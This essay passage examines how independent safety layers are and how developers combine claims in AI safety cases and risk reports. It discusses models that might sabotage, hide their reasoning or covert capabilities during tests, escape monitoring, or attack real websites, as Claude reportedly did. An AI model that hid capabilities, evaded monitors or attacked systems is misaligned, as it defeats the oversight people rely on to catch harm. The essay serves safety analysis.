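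This is easiest when different people own the safeguards and the safeguards work in different ways. For instance, a security team can keep live keys off the laptops, a classifier can review commands, and the hosting company can hold deleted data for 48 hours where no customer key can reach it. The administrator in the outage could bypass the first two but not the third. Separate owners are not enough if they rely on the same login system or copied the same configuration.

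The company should then test the safeguards together on a copy of the live system. It can instruct an agent to destroy the data, see what stops it, switch that safeguard off and repeat the test. Testing this way also reveals safeguards that aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a lapse at a company that takes these filters seriously. An estimate based on how well a filter works when it is on would not have accounted for this lapse.

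Sometimes one safeguard is almost enough to justify a low estimate. If the agent can't reach any key that can delete the database, for example, an engineer can check that directly. The remaining risk is mostly that the engineer missed a route or that someone later adds a key. Dung and Mai argue for several layers in AI safety because no single technique is dependable enough, and they point out that relying on one technique with a 1% failure rate leaves a 1% risk. That is a good argument when the technique is training a model to behave well, but it is weaker when an engineer can check the safeguard directly.

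### Dependence in developers' safety arguments

AI developers face a similar problem when they argue that a model is safe. Some set out a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method for scoring such arguments, using the example of a case that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The method treats the claims as independent and all necessary, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the score, and a more thorough case can look weaker. Five claims at 95% confidence give a score of 77%, and ten give 60%.

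Assuming independence is cautious here, unlike in an estimate of mishaps, because claims that tend to be true together make the case stronger than the product of their probabilities indicates. As one remedy, the paper discusses giving extra credit when two claims rest on sufficiently different mechanisms.

Anthropic's risk reports concern sabotage by a model rather than accidents, but they also have to combine several claims. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, bad at hiding its reasoning and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It used the first claim to support the second. For each claim, it asked whether the model could have faked the evidence, which is a sensible way to look for a shared cause. Anthropic gave no precise probability because its staff couldn't agree on one.

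A more capable model could weaken several of these claims at once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as highly capable at many tasks that take a specialist hours or days. The update assesses separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic calls the sources of evidence "often independent", but tests of the model's ability to act covertly contribute to both assessments. The update also links the two directly, because the situations that trigger rare bad behaviour might also be good opportunities for damage. Anthropic expects "such conjunctions to be rare, but possible".

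Anthropic's August 2026 report deals with dependence more fully. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and multiplies three quantities for each: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim were false, many of its others would fail too.

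That is the right shared cause to name, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first claim is false, and that three other protections each fail 2% of the time if that claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. All three then fail together 0.63% of the time, and more than 99% of those joint failures happen when the first claim is false. Multiplying their average failure rates would give less than 0.01%. With any similar numbers, the probability that the first claim is false matters far more than the details of the other three protections.

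Anthropic also adjusts some of its judgments for dependence. It is less confident that it can prevent harm from widespread misalignment it doesn't know about than from the kinds it has already seen. thezvi thinks even this is too optimistic, because misalignment that escaped every test would probably escape the monitoring as well. That objection is sound, because it judges the monitoring given that the earlier tests have failed.

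The evidence for the first claim has the same weakness, since a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them. thezvi adds that Anthropic didn't notice Claude's attacks on real websites during its own evaluations until OpenAI's incident prompted a search of old transcripts. Claude wasn't hiding those attacks, so they don't show covert ability, but their late discovery counts against the assumption that Anthropic would notice.

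Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its earlier reports. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but chose the higher one because of its uncertainty. That was a reasonable correction, given how many claims depend on the first. An outside review would add a check that Anthropic doesn't run. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot, but according to The Next Web, the trust that can now demand an audit of these reports hasn't asked for one.
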